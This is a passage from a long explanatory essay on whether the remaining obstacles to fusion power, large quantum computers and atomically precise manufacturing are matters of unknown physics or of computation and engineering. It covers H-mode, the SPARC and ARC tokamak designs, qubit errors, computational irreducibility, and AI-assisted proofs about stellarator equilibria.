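The years before its discovery had been discouraging. In the 1970s the confinement time in tokamaks rose in proportion to the density of the plasma, so researchers expected the triple product to rise with the square of the density. According to Wagner, cleaner walls then allowed higher densities, but the confinement time stopped rising. Powerful external heaters arrived at about the same time and made confinement worse. In 1984 the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston presented an analysis of many machines, which showed that the confinement time fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the heating power. Some colleagues called this the "Goldston Catastrophe".

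On 4 February 1982 Wagner was heating plasmas with beams of fast atoms in ASDEX, a tokamak in Garching, near Munich. In the middle of a series of very uniform plasmas, the plasma suddenly began to hold its heat twice as well. The change took milliseconds, and nobody had altered the heating power or anything else. "It wasn't predicted, it just happened," Wagner recalls in ITER's *How Fritz Wagner "discovered" the H-Mode*. Some senior colleagues mistook the new bursts at the plasma's edge for a familiar instability in the core and took little interest. Wagner, who was new to fusion, spent the weekend studying the data and became convinced that the change was real. Other physicists "grilled" Wagner for hours at a conference in Baltimore, but several tokamaks soon reproduced the improved state, now called H-mode, and a stellarator did so in 1993. ITER says its own machine would have had to be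 twice as large and twice as expensive without H-mode.

Physicists then spent more than forty years trying to calculate what they had seen. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *When heat transport flips* (2026) describes the first simulation in which H-mode forms from basic physics alone, without the transition being programmed in. Simulating 50 milliseconds took a supercomputer a year. After about 32 milliseconds the flow of heat at the edge briefly reversed, and within another tenth of a millisecond the steep rise in pressure typical of H-mode had built up. The simulated behaviour resembled the experiment, but the numbers did not yet agree. Later simulations in Zholobenko and Jenko's *Pre L-H Transition Radial Electric Field and Transport Validations* (2026) did match the electric field measured at the plasma's edge as it approached the transition, though only the versions that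 included gas turning into plasma there gave realistic densities.

H-mode required no new physical laws. It follows from equations known long before it was observed, so in the terms used here it was an uncomputed consequence. Supporters of the strong form of the claim can fairly argue that simulation with enough computing power might have revealed it without ASDEX, and might reveal the next such state before anyone builds the machine. But the people who simulated H-mode knew what they were looking for, took the conditions from a real tokamak, and still got some of the numbers wrong. Unexpected behaviour can also be unwelcome, as when the confinement time stopped rising with density.

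### Self-heating, disruptions and exhaust

The next unknown is the behavior of a *burning plasma*, which gets most of its heat from its own reactions. Helium nuclei carry one fifth of the fusion power, which is Q times the external heating, so they supply Q/(Q + 5) of the total heating. At Q = 0.67, the record for magnetic confinement, they supplied 12%. At the Q of 11 that CFS expects from SPARC, they would supply 69%. In ARC, with over a gigawatt of fusion power and about 20 megawatts of external heating, they would supply roughly 90%.

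Operators can turn external heating up or down, but self-heating depends on the plasma's temperature and density, which in turn depend on turbulence. Fast helium nuclei can also set off waves that throw them out of the plasma before they give up their energy. Nobody has been able to study self-heating under power-plant conditions. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) points out that a commercial plant needs even more self-heating than SPARC or ITER, so neither machine will fully reproduce those conditions. The laser facility at Livermore has made plasmas that heat themselves, but they last less than a billionth of a second.

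A *disruption* is the sudden loss of the whole plasma. In ARC, a plasma current of 12 million amperes could disappear within milliseconds. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* lists the consequences: the heat can melt a thin layer of the wall, the collapsing magnetic field puts large forces on the metal, and the voltage it creates can accelerate electrons into a damaging beam. Each of these runaway electrons can knock others to high speed, and this multiplication grows exponentially with the plasma current, so experience at two million amperes is a poor guide to what happens at 12 million.

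CFS expects some disruptions and is designing ARC to survive about one a day. When sensors detect one coming, valves will inject neon and hydrogen so that the plasma radiates its energy in all directions. This has worked on several tokamaks. A special coil to scatter runaway electrons is less certain. *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026) proposes it as an option in case gas injection leaves gaps in protection, and CFS plans to try it on SPARC.

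Even without disruptions, ARC's plasma would give off around 240 megawatts as heat and light, in addition to the energy of the neutrons. Magnetic fields guide much of this power to the *divertors*, chambers at the top and bottom of the machine that also remove the helium. Unless the heat spreads out on the way, it will destroy the surfaces there. CFS plans to add a little argon or neon to make the plasma in the divertor glow, which spreads the heat over more of the wall and leaves a layer of cool gas in front of it. Other tokamaks already do this at lower power. The difficulty is keeping the edge cool while the core stays hot, since too much of the added gas in the core would cool and dilute the fuel.

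### Neutrons and tritium

Even a perfect theory of plasma would not help with neutron damage to the reactor wall. Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion have an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with about 2 MeV for a typical neutron newly released by fission. Fusion neutrons knock atoms in the wall out of place. Some also change one element into another, producing helium that collects in bubbles and can make steel swell and turn brittle. In steel, fusion neutrons produce more than ten times as much helium per displaced atom as neutrons in most fission reactors, so decades of fission data are only partly relevant. No existing source makes enough 14 MeV neutrons to age samples the way a power plant would.

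Simulations can follow the atoms around a single collision for a tiny fraction of a second, but whether a weld cracks after five years depends on its impurities, its grain structure and how it was made. Ryan Sweeney, who manages disruption physics at CFS, says in the company's question-and-answer session that fewer materials are suitable for ARC than for SPARC, and that designers must consider how strong those materials will be at the end of their life. Sweeney calls the design of structures that can withstand disruptions "a hurdle and not a showstopper". CFS intends to replace ARC's vacuum vessel from time to time, so the vessel's materials need to last for years rather than decades.

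Tritium is the other problem that a better plasma would not solve. A plant with ARC's output would burn nearly 60 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation, about twice the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own in a *blanket*, a layer around the plasma that contains lithium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and a neutron that hits lithium can produce one new tritium nucleus. Some neutrons hit the structure instead, so designers add a material such as beryllium, which can release two neutrons when a fast one hits it. ARC's blanket would be a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine.

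Physicists know these reactions well enough to calculate that a plant can make more tritium than it uses, but the surplus is perhaps 10%. They know much less about how much tritium would soak into pipes and walls, and how quickly operators could extract it from hot salt. No fusion machine has yet made its own fuel, and SPARC won't either. CFS will study tritium production separately and combine it with a fusion machine for the first time in ARC.

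### The case that the rest is engineering

SPARC's designers aimed to build a tokamak that would not depend on new discoveries. *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to improve a tokamak: find a new plasma state such as H-mode, make the machine bigger, or strengthen the magnetic field. ITER had to be big because the superconductors available to its designers limited the field in the plasma to about 5 or 6 tesla. Tapes made from a newer superconductor, one of the cuprates, allow SPARC a field of 12.2 tesla. The formulas that predict a Q of 10 for ITER predict about 11 for SPARC, which has 2% of ITER's volume.

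Experiments support this approach. The tokamak Alcator C-Mod, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used strong magnets in a small machine and in 2016 set a record for plasma pressure that still stands. Fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so a plasma at twice the pressure needs a quarter of the volume for the same output (Shankland, 2026, *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*). The magnets were the riskiest part of the plan, and CFS has now tested 13 of SPARC's main coils, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

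SPARC also has a lot of room for error. Creely and colleagues calculate that it would exceed its goal of Q = 2 even if it held heat only 0.7 times as well as the standard law predicts. Under the most pessimistic law that Butt and colleagues examined, that factor would be 0.69. Rodriguez-Fernandez (2024) finds that the machine could pass Q = 1 without H-mode. As far as the plasma is concerned, SPARC is therefore quite likely to break even.

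Five peer-reviewed papers make the corresponding case for ARC. They have 58 co-authors, two thirds of them from outside CFS, and draw on about 100 detailed supercomputer simulations. CFS summarises them as showing that the plant needs no breakthroughs or new mechanisms beyond those that decades of tokamak research have established. The design keeps the plasma at less than half the pressure at which a major instability would set in. *Characterization of Predicted Confinement and Transport in an ARC-class Tokamak Power Plant* (Holland, Howard and colleagues, 2024) also predicts that heat will move through ARC's core in much the same way as through SPARC's, so a test on the smaller SPARC should be informative about ARC.

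### How a design could still fail

CFS has a commercial interest in its plant, but its critics mostly accept its physics and doubt its margins for error. ARC has much less room for error than SPARC. According to *ARC Physics Basis Overview*, the target of 400 megawatts assumes 0.9 times the standard confinement. The two laws that Butt and colleagues prefer give 0.88 and 0.75 for SPARC. If ARC had the same values, it would fall slightly short in the first case and badly short in the second.

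Butt and colleagues also compared the fusion power of past and planned tokamaks and found that it rises roughly with the square of the plasma current. On that trend, a gigawatt takes at least 20 million amperes. ARC has 12 million, for which the fitted formula gives only about 280 megawatts. This is only a warning, because the fit has nine data points, two of them predictions for unfinished machines, and leaves out machine size and field strength. High-field designers would say that ARC's field is what makes it different. Butt and colleagues find that a stronger field does little for confinement directly, but it lets a machine of a given size carry more current before the plasma becomes unstable.

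The designs of ARC and of STEP, a planned British plant, rest on extrapolation from decades of experiments in which no plasma ignited. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) objects to this method. It argues that if such an extrapolation conflicts with a basic law such as Faraday's law of induction, designers must trust the law. It suggests using SPARC to clarify how operators can control a power plant's plasma, and asks whether this should happen before CFS settles ARC's design.

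Stellarators have a more basic modelling problem. Designers look for plasma equilibria with equations that treat the plasma as a single fluid, but Ruth, Burby and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical equilibrium model for stellarators*, point out that these equations generally have no smooth solution for a twisted, asymmetric field. Computer programs produce thin sheets of current whose width depends on the grid spacing, a sign that the sheets come from the numerical method. Ruth and colleagues propose a model in which the forces balance only on average, while the magnetic field fluctuates rapidly. If real plasmas behave this way, programs that optimise stellarators with the usual equations may be optimising partly for an artefact.

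None of this would make fusion impossible. Building a larger machine is a known remedy for most of the shortfalls, and Hillesheim says that results from SPARC will help decide how large ARC must be. But a larger plant costs more, and a working plant that loses money would not provide cheap electricity.

### Qubits that drift, bursts of errors and too many wires

For quantum engineers, the main unknowns are in the materials. A superconducting qubit is a small electrical circuit, and the thin oxide layers on and inside it contain atomic-scale defects. A defect can absorb the qubit's energy if the two have the same frequency. The defects' frequencies change over time, so a qubit that works well in the morning may be among the worst by evening. Nobody can calculate in advance where the defects on a particular chip will be.

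Drift matters more as computations get longer. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), by Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, notes that teams now handle it by stopping the computation to recalibrate, but useful algorithms may have to run for days or months. It also predicts that as the common errors disappear, a growing number of rare ones will limit performance, some of them from "yet unknown device physics". Here the phrase refers to behaviour of a particular device that nobody has yet measured, not to an unknown law of physics.

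Error correction works best when errors strike qubits independently, but a cosmic ray makes qubits across a chip fail together. It shakes the material and breaks up many of the paired electrons that make it superconduct. On one of Google's earlier processors this happened about every ten seconds. Engineers have since made qubits less sensitive to these impacts by changing the superconducting layers around the junctions. In its 2024 experiment on error correction, Google still found a burst of errors about once an hour and did not know the cause. That rate is impressive for a laboratory test, but a computation that takes a week would need far longer between failures.

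Wiring is a more ordinary problem. Most superconducting qubits need their own control lines, which run from electronics at room temperature to a chip at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Every cable brings in heat, and at the coldest stage a typical refrigerator can remove only tens of millionths of a watt. This is manageable for a few hundred qubits but not for a million. Engineers are working on control chips that operate in the cold, on sharing lines between qubits and on linking several refrigerators. Someone also has to set all the controls, which is a huge search problem but doesn't require new laws of physics. In Google's experiment, a code with 49 qubits had over a thousand adjustable settings, so at the same rate a million qubits would have more than 20 million.

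### Could nature forbid large quantum computers?

Gil Kalai thinks the obstacle is more fundamental, based on an argument from the theory of computation. Kalai argues that a quantum processor without error correction is so sensitive to noise that an ordinary computer could easily produce whatever part of its output survives. Good error-correcting codes require even better hardware than clearly outperforming ordinary computers does. Kalai reasons that such a computationally weak device can't lead to either, and so expects that engineers will be unable to reduce the noise enough. Kalai also predicts that errors will be strongly correlated between *entangled* qubits, whose measurement results are linked in a way that no separate description of each qubit can reproduce. In a highly entangled state, large numbers of qubits should fail together.

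Kalai's correlations would come with the entanglement that a quantum computer needs to work, whereas cosmic rays come from outside and engineers can shield against them or design around them. The usual reply is that noise comes from physical interactions, mostly between neighbouring parts, and that nothing known about those interactions would make them depend on how entangled the whole machine is or how hard its computation would be to simulate. Kalai's conjectures describe the errors more clearly than they explain what would cause them.

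The best evidence so far against Kalai's view is that error correction has improved with code size. In Google's 2024 experiment, each step from distance 3 to 5 to 7 cut the logical error rate by slightly more than half, as theory predicts when errors are mostly independent. If the noise had been as correlated as Kalai expects, adding qubits should have barely changed the error rate or raised it. Kalai has questioned Google's data since its 2019 experiments, but the result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his conjectures.

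The experiment tested only a single logical qubit, which stored information and did no computing, so it could not have revealed correlations that appear only when hundreds of logical qubits are entangled. It also covered only two steps. The distance-7 code in Google's later experiment still fails about once in 1,300 cycles, and long algorithms may need about one failure in a trillion. Reaching that at the same rate of improvement would take about 27 more steps, although better hardware would reduce the number.

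Gerard 't Hooft, who shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the theory behind the weak force, has a different reason for doubt. He suspects that quantum mechanics is a statistical description of something deterministic underneath, similar to a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that update step by step according to fixed rules. The cells would be close to the *Planck length* in size, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and would update around 10⁴³ times a second. If so, no quantum computer could do more than an ordinary computer with one memory cell in each of those tiny volumes, running at that speed. He expects that factoring numbers with millions of digits, for example, will remain impossible unless someone finds a much better classical method.

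This limit is very high, since one cubic metre of such a computer would perform about 10¹⁴⁸ operations a second. The best published classical methods need roughly 10³⁵ operations to factor a 617-digit number of the kind that protects much internet traffic, so 't Hooft could still be right even if a quantum computer broke that encryption. A more direct test would be an error-free machine with several hundred logical qubits, running a calculation for which no classical shortcut exists. If quantum computers failed for either Kalai's or 't Hooft's reason, that would be among the most important discoveries in physics for a century. In 2012 Scott Aaronson offered $100,000 to anyone who could show convincingly that large quantum computers are impossible in the physical world.

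## Computational irreducibility and the cost of calculating from known laws

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn their outcome without working through every step. His argument draws on cellular automata, the family of systems that includes Gerard 't Hooft's grid of cells beneath quantum mechanics. If plasmas and materials are computationally irreducible, people could know every relevant law and still have no quick way to calculate what a machine will do, however good their AI.

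### A simple rule with no known shortcut

Wolfram's favourite example is a cellular automaton called rule 30. It starts from a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and adds new rows underneath. If the cells directly above and to the upper right of a new cell are both white, the new cell copies the colour of the cell to its upper left. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The left side of the pattern soon becomes fairly regular, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) looks random as far as anyone has computed it.

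Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about that column. One is whether any method can find the nth cell in fewer than about n steps. Running the rule takes about n² updates, so the millionth cell takes about a trillion. Nobody has found a method that fast or proved that none exists.

It is also not known whether the column ever starts to repeat, though it doesn't in the first billion cells. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that it can never settle on a single colour, but it might still end up alternating between two colours or repeating some longer pattern. Irreducibility is therefore still a conjecture even for Rule 30, the example that made it famous.

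A rule that looks just as simple can have a shortcut. In rule 22, a new cell is black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a formula for the number of black cells in any row, based on the row number in binary. Row one million is two million cells wide, and it takes a minute to work out from the formula that 128 of them are black.

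### Wolfram's argument about AI

Wolfram applies this idea to AI in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024). He treats every natural process as a computation and argues from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which all computations above a low threshold of complexity are equally sophisticated. A brain or an AI is then only as sophisticated as a turbulent fluid, so neither can consistently work out what the fluid will do in fewer steps than the fluid itself takes. However, every irreducible process also has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little effort. Wolfram thinks that science has always worked inside such pockets, and that AI is a new way to find more of them but cannot get beyond them.

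Wolfram tested this on a small scale by training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then having it continue new patterns. The network did well where the pattern was simple, but elsewhere it got only the rough appearance right. He got similar results with another network that predicted the paths of three bodies attracting one another by gravity.

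These tests are weak evidence. The networks were tiny by current standards, and a network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. Wolfram concedes that better engineering might change the results and even the overall conclusion. The principle behind the argument is unproved. In a retrospective 15 years after *A New Kind of Science* introduced the principle, Wolfram wrote that it "might not be true".

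In his essay, Wolfram expected irreducibility to make it hard for AI to help much at the frontier of mathematics, but this has already turned out to be wrong. In September 2026, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, checked in Lean, that a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down in finite time. The proof does not reduce the computation needed to simulate turbulence. Irreducible problems may well exist in mathematics, but AI can get much further than Wolfram expected before it reaches them.

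The essay also defines AI narrowly, as a network trained on examples, whereas supporters of the strong form of the claim are counting on systems that can also run simulations. Wolfram agrees that an AI able to run the automaton's rule could predict everything the automaton does, but with great computational effort. His argument doesn't establish how much effort the calculations that engineers need would take.

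### Four limits that are easy to confuse

Irreducibility limits how far anyone can reduce the number of steps in a calculation. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems have no method much faster than the obvious one, but they constructed those problems for the proof. Nobody has proved the same for a plasma, a fluid or rule 30. An irreducible process can still be practical to calculate, as the first billion cells of rule 30 show. Whether a calculation is practical depends on the number of steps and how long the computer takes over each one.

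*Chaos* is the rapid growth of small errors. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting measurements about a thousand times as accurate. Mathematicians have proved that some systems are chaotic, including a famous simplified model of the weather, and there is strong numerical evidence for many others. But chaos does not imply irreducibility. One chaotic system starts with a fraction between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops any whole number. Errors double at every step, yet a simple formula gives the millionth result directly. Conversely, Rule 30 has no known shortcut even though its starting row contains no error. Wolfram also separates the two ideas, and in *Intrinsic limits in science* he suspects that chaos is not a true limit at all.

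A problem is *undecidable* if no single method can give the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) found a similar limit in quantum physics. The *spectral gap* is the difference in energy between a system's lowest-energy state, or *ground state*, and the next state up. It strongly affects how a material behaves near absolute zero.

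The proof uses an infinite square grid of particles that interact only with their neighbours. Cubitt and colleagues designed the interactions so that the ground state contains a complete record of a computer running a program. A tiling pattern that never repeats provides room for many copies of this record, so their small effects on the energy add up. The grid has a spectral gap if the program stops and no gap if it runs forever. A method that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

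This theorem has little bearing on engineering because it applies to infinite grids. The gap of any finite piece can be calculated, though the calculation may be enormous. Cubitt and colleagues also note that physicists may still be able to solve particular cases. A later proof extended the theorem from grids to chains of particles, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) showed that adding a certain extremely weak interaction to those chains makes the question decidable again. The 2026 result covers only that family of chains, but it suggests that undecidability of this kind may depend on interactions more exact than any real material has.

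*Computational hardness* concerns how the computation a problem requires grows with its size. For general quantum systems, finding the ground-state energy is *QMA-complete*. QMA is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a "yes", given the right quantum state as evidence. "Complete" means a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Alexei Kitaev proved the first version of this result around 1999, and others extended it to qubits on a flat grid that interact only with their neighbours.

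Most experts believe that the worst cases take exponential time even on a quantum computer, but nobody has proved it. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), the particle physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, point out that parts of the accepted view of what quantum and ordinary computers can do remain unproven.

Cellular automata show why hardness matters for design. Running one forwards for K steps takes a manageable number of updates. The reverse problem is to decide whether any starting pattern leads to a given string of K cells after K steps. Condrey mentions that this problem is *NP-complete* for some simple rules, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. Designing a machine is often a reverse problem too, since engineers know what behaviour they want and must find a structure that produces it.

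### Two costs worked out

Describing a quantum system exactly takes a lot of memory. A group of 50 qubits has 2⁵⁰ possible strings of 0s and 1s, about 1.1 million billion, and a complete description needs a number for the weight of each string. At 16 bytes per number, that comes to 18 petabytes, roughly the memory of the largest supercomputers. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so 60 qubits need about a thousand times as much as 50. A complete description of 300 qubits would contain more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

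Simulating turbulence takes a lot of computation for a different reason. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and a direct simulation has to include all of them. The *Reynolds number* is a flow's speed times its size times the fluid's density, divided by the fluid's viscosity. In a standard theory from 1941, the ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest grows as the Reynolds number to the power 3/4.

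To include the smallest eddies, a simulation therefore needs about Re³ᐟ⁴ grid points in each of three directions, or Re⁹ᐟ⁴ in total, where Re is the Reynolds number. The time steps must also be short enough that the fluid does not skip over a grid point, so their number grows as Re³ᐟ⁴. The total computation therefore grows as Re³. At ten times the Reynolds number, a simulation needs about 180 times as many grid points and nearly six times as many steps, or about a thousand times as much computation. Coffee stirred in a cup has a Reynolds number of around 10,000. The Reynolds number for an airliner's wing is at least a thousand times higher, so a direct simulation takes at least a billion times as much computation.

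Large increases in computing power are much more useful for simulating turbulence than for exact quantum calculations. A computer a million times as powerful would raise the limit for an exact quantum description from 50 qubits to about 70. It would also allow turbulence simulations at a hundred times the Reynolds number, which could be enough to go from simulating a laboratory model to simulating a full-sized machine.

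The Reynolds number is only a rough guide to plasma, which follows different equations. Detailed simulations of a tokamak track particles by position in three dimensions and by velocity in two more. A grid with just 100 points in each of these five dimensions has ten billion points.

### Most useful cases are easier than the worst case

A hardness proof shows that some cases of a problem are probably very difficult, but those cases can be rare or artificial. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia list several reasons why chains of quantum particles are usually much easier than the undecidable examples suggest. If a chain has a spectral gap, each part of its ground state is strongly linked only to nearby parts. Physicists can then describe the ground state with small tables of numbers, one for each basic state of each particle. A qubit has two basic states, 0 and 1, so 50 qubits need 100 tables. If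 each table is 100 by 100, this takes a million numbers, or 16 megabytes instead of the 18 petabytes needed to store the full state directly.

If a material's ground state is extremely hard to find, the material itself will probably not reach it. For example, ordinary glass would have lower energy as a crystal, but its atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement as it cools. A solid that reliably forms the same crystal is therefore more likely to have a ground state that is easy to find. Proteins are similar, since evolution has favoured those that fold dependably. AI predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well, but Wolfram suspects that it would do worse on random ones.

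Typical cases are not always easy, though. For example, most products of two large primes seem hard to factor. An engineer can't tell from a proof about worst cases whether a particular plasma or molecule is hard to calculate. The only way to find out is to try good methods and compare the results with measurements.

### Engineers can avoid what they cannot predict

Scientists have to study whatever exists in nature, but engineers can choose designs whose behavior they know how to calculate. Aircraft designers keep the air flowing smoothly over the wing in normal flight, partly because the flow becomes violent and hard to predict when it separates from the surface. Digital chips treat a range of voltages as 0 and another range as 1, so their designers can ignore most small disturbances. Drexler's proposals for atomically precise manufacturing use stiff structures for much the same reason.

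Wolfram accepts that many of the equations studied for engineering tend to avoid irreducibility, although fluid turbulence does not. Elsewhere Wolfram argues that people who use only technology they understand miss most of what is possible. That is a fair point about the best conceivable machine, but a power plant can work without being one. The stronger objection to relying on understood technology is that designers cannot always avoid irreducibility. In a tokamak, for example, the plasma has to be very hot in the middle and much cooler at the edge, and that difference drives turbulence.

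### Simple descriptions of complicated things

Engineers rarely need every detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many for anyone to track, but pressure, volume and temperature are enough to design a bicycle pump.

In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) tested whether such simplifications exist for irreducible systems. They grouped the cells of an automaton into small blocks and replaced each block with a single cell. Then they looked for a rule that would predict the blocks without using the details inside them. Of the 256 simplest automata, 240 had such a rule. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Its detailed behaviour is a strong candidate for irreducibility, yet some of its large-scale behaviour is predictable.

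This weakens Wolfram's argument considerably, because there may be shortcuts for the quantities people care about even when there are none for the details. But it does not guarantee that a useful simplification exists. Some of the new rules keep so little information that their predictions are reliable but unhelpful. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found no simplification for rule 30 with the block sizes they tried. Finding the right quantities for a plasma has mostly required experiments, as it did for the formulas for energy confinement time. These formulas replace all the turbulence with a few measurable quantities, but different versions give considerably different predictions for SPARC.

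### Letting a quantum computer do the calculation

An ordinary computer does not have enough memory to store the state of 50 interacting two-state quantum particles, but 50 qubits can represent them directly. Richard Feynman proposed using quantum machines this way in the early 1980s, and Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that the number of operations they need to simulate such a system over time grows at a manageable rate.

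Spiropulu and Neven give an example from laser fusion. Physicists need to know how strongly the dense plasma in a fuel pellet slows the fast helium nuclei that heat it, but they can produce these conditions only for an instant. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that collecting one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could calculate the slowing instead, although it would need far more reliable qubits than today's machines have.

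Even quantum computers probably cannot find ground states quickly in the worst cases, because the problem is QMA-complete. They do not remove irreducibility either, since Dominic Berry and colleagues proved in 2007 that no general quantum method can simulate a system for twice as long without roughly twice the work. A quantum computer still has to work through most of the steps, although it makes each one feasible. Its advantage is much less clear for tokamak turbulence, which is mostly a problem of classical physics.

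### What is left for each technology

For fusion, no known theorem rules out calculating how a plasma will behave. Operators need to know how fast heat escapes on average, not where each eddy goes, and they can handle some of the chaos by continually measuring and correcting the plasma. The remaining obstacle is computing time. At the speed of the first H-mode simulation, a supercomputer would take 200 years to simulate ten seconds of plasma. Learned plasma simulators can greatly reduce this time if they capture the right large-scale behaviour, which researchers have to check on a real machine.

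Neutron damage is a harder problem for direct simulation. A simulation that follows individual atoms advances in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so five years in a power plant would need more than 10²³ steps. Even at a million steps a second, which is very fast for today's computers, that would take five billion years. More processors let a simulation include more atoms, but the steps must still be calculated one after another. Researchers therefore use simplified models that skip from one important event to the next, and those models can miss events that nobody thought to include.

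Exact simulation of a whole quantum computer becomes impossible at about the size where the machine becomes useful, but designers don't need it for much of their work. The surface code detects errors using a special set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate quickly, even for thousands of qubits. Engineers can use these simulations to compare codes and decoders, as long as they assume fairly simple kinds of error. Real devices also have more complicated errors and drifting defects, and beyond small groups of qubits people have to study those on the hardware. For some tasks they can at least check the final answer easily, such as by multiplying two factors to see if they give the original number.

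For atomically precise manufacturing, stiff structures made of common elements are among the easier quantum systems to calculate, and general proofs that quantum systems are hard to calculate have little bearing on them. It is harder to calculate accurately what happens when a tool makes or breaks a bond. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the energy barrier to a reaction changes its predicted rate by a factor of about 50. Common approximations to the Schrödinger equation are often wrong by that much. More accurate methods exist for small groups of atoms, so more computing power would help, and quantum computers might help with the hardest reactions. But a factory would have to repeat each step an enormous number of times, and an unwanted reaction too rare to appear in a simulation could still ruin the product.

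## What AI has achieved by calculation alone

Some progress in fusion and quantum computing needs no laboratory work. AI systems have helped prove theorems about plasmas and quantum algorithms, simulate machines that nobody has built, and search for better designs. Nanotechnology also has simulated molecular machines. A correct proof gives certainty only about the equations it starts from. A design found by search scores well on the formula the search used, but that formula may leave out something important.

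### Grad's doubt about stellarators

In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad argued that the plasma equilibria stellarator designers want probably do not exist. An ideal equilibrium obeys two equations,

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p and ∇ · B = 0

where B is the magnetic field and p the pressure. The first is the balance of magnetic force and pressure. The second is the general rule that magnetic field lines have no loose ends. It follows from the first equation that the pressure is the same all along a field line. To confine a plasma, the surfaces of equal pressure should be nested inside one another, like the layers of insulation on a cable bent into a ring. The pressure is highest on a closed curve in the middle, the *magnetic axis*.

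A perfect tokamak's symmetry reduces the equations to a two-dimensional problem with many known solutions. In a stellarator, field lines that close on themselves make the equations harder to solve. For example, a line might go twice round the ring and five times round the tube before it returns to its starting point. The current along the line must also return to its starting value. Where there is a pressure gradient, this requires the integral of 1/|B| along the line to be the same for every line on that surface.

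The *rotational transform*, the number of turns a field line makes round the tube per trip round the ring, usually varies from surface to surface. Where it is a fraction such as 5/2, the field lines close. There are fractions between any two numbers, so the condition has to hold on infinitely many surfaces in every part of the plasma. The obvious way to satisfy it is to keep the pressure constant near each of these surfaces, but a plasma with the same pressure everywhere isn't confined.

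Grad called a general class of smooth solutions "very unlikely" (quoted in Landreman, 2026, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*). In 1985 he went further and conjectured that no solutions come in families that vary smoothly with a parameter, apart from some symmetric exceptions.

People design stellarators by computing equilibria of this kind. According to *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026), two of the main computer codes, VMEC and DESC, assume that nested surfaces exist and then look for the set that best balances the forces. If Grad was right, these codes were often approximating equilibria that do not exist.

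### The counterexamples of 2026

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues started from a known equilibrium in an infinitely long, straight tube whose elliptical cross-section changes orientation along its length. They bent the tube into a ring made of N identical pieces. Bending upsets the balance of forces, but only slightly if N is large, because the ring is then big and curves gently. They showed that a sequence of corrections leads to an exact, smooth solution for every sufficiently large N. Each solution looks the same after a rotation by one piece, but has none of the symmetries that the conjecture requires.

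Researchers set up the problem in July 2026 and wrote a detailed roadmap for the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 filled in technical details, helped with calculations and gave feedback on parts of the plan that were too sketchy. The same models wrote the Lean code with continuous guidance, and the researchers switched to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for the last stages. Lean accepted the main theorem. People supplied the strategy, but the models saved them a great deal of labour, since the paper is nearly 150 pages long.

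The resulting field is unusual for fusion. It is zero along the magnetic axis, and its lines circle the tube without going around the ring.

Matt Landreman, a stellarator physicist at the University of Maryland, found much simpler counterexamples with GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed every equation by hand. The first family comes from stretching a symmetric field that physicists have known since the 1960s. If B₀ is the old field, the new one is

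B(**x**) = A B₀(A⁻¹**x**)

where A multiplies x by √(1 + ε), multiplies y by √(1 − ε) and leaves the height z alone. The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how far the result departs from symmetry.

The forces in this field still balance after it is stretched, which is not usually true of fields. The tension in the field lines pulls with components −x, −y and −4z, like a set of springs, and stretching doesn't change this. A pressure equal to a constant minus (x² + y² + 4z² + |B|²)/2 therefore balances the forces exactly. A point moving along a field line oscillates once in x and y for every two oscillations in z, so every line closes after one trip round the ring and two turns round the tube.

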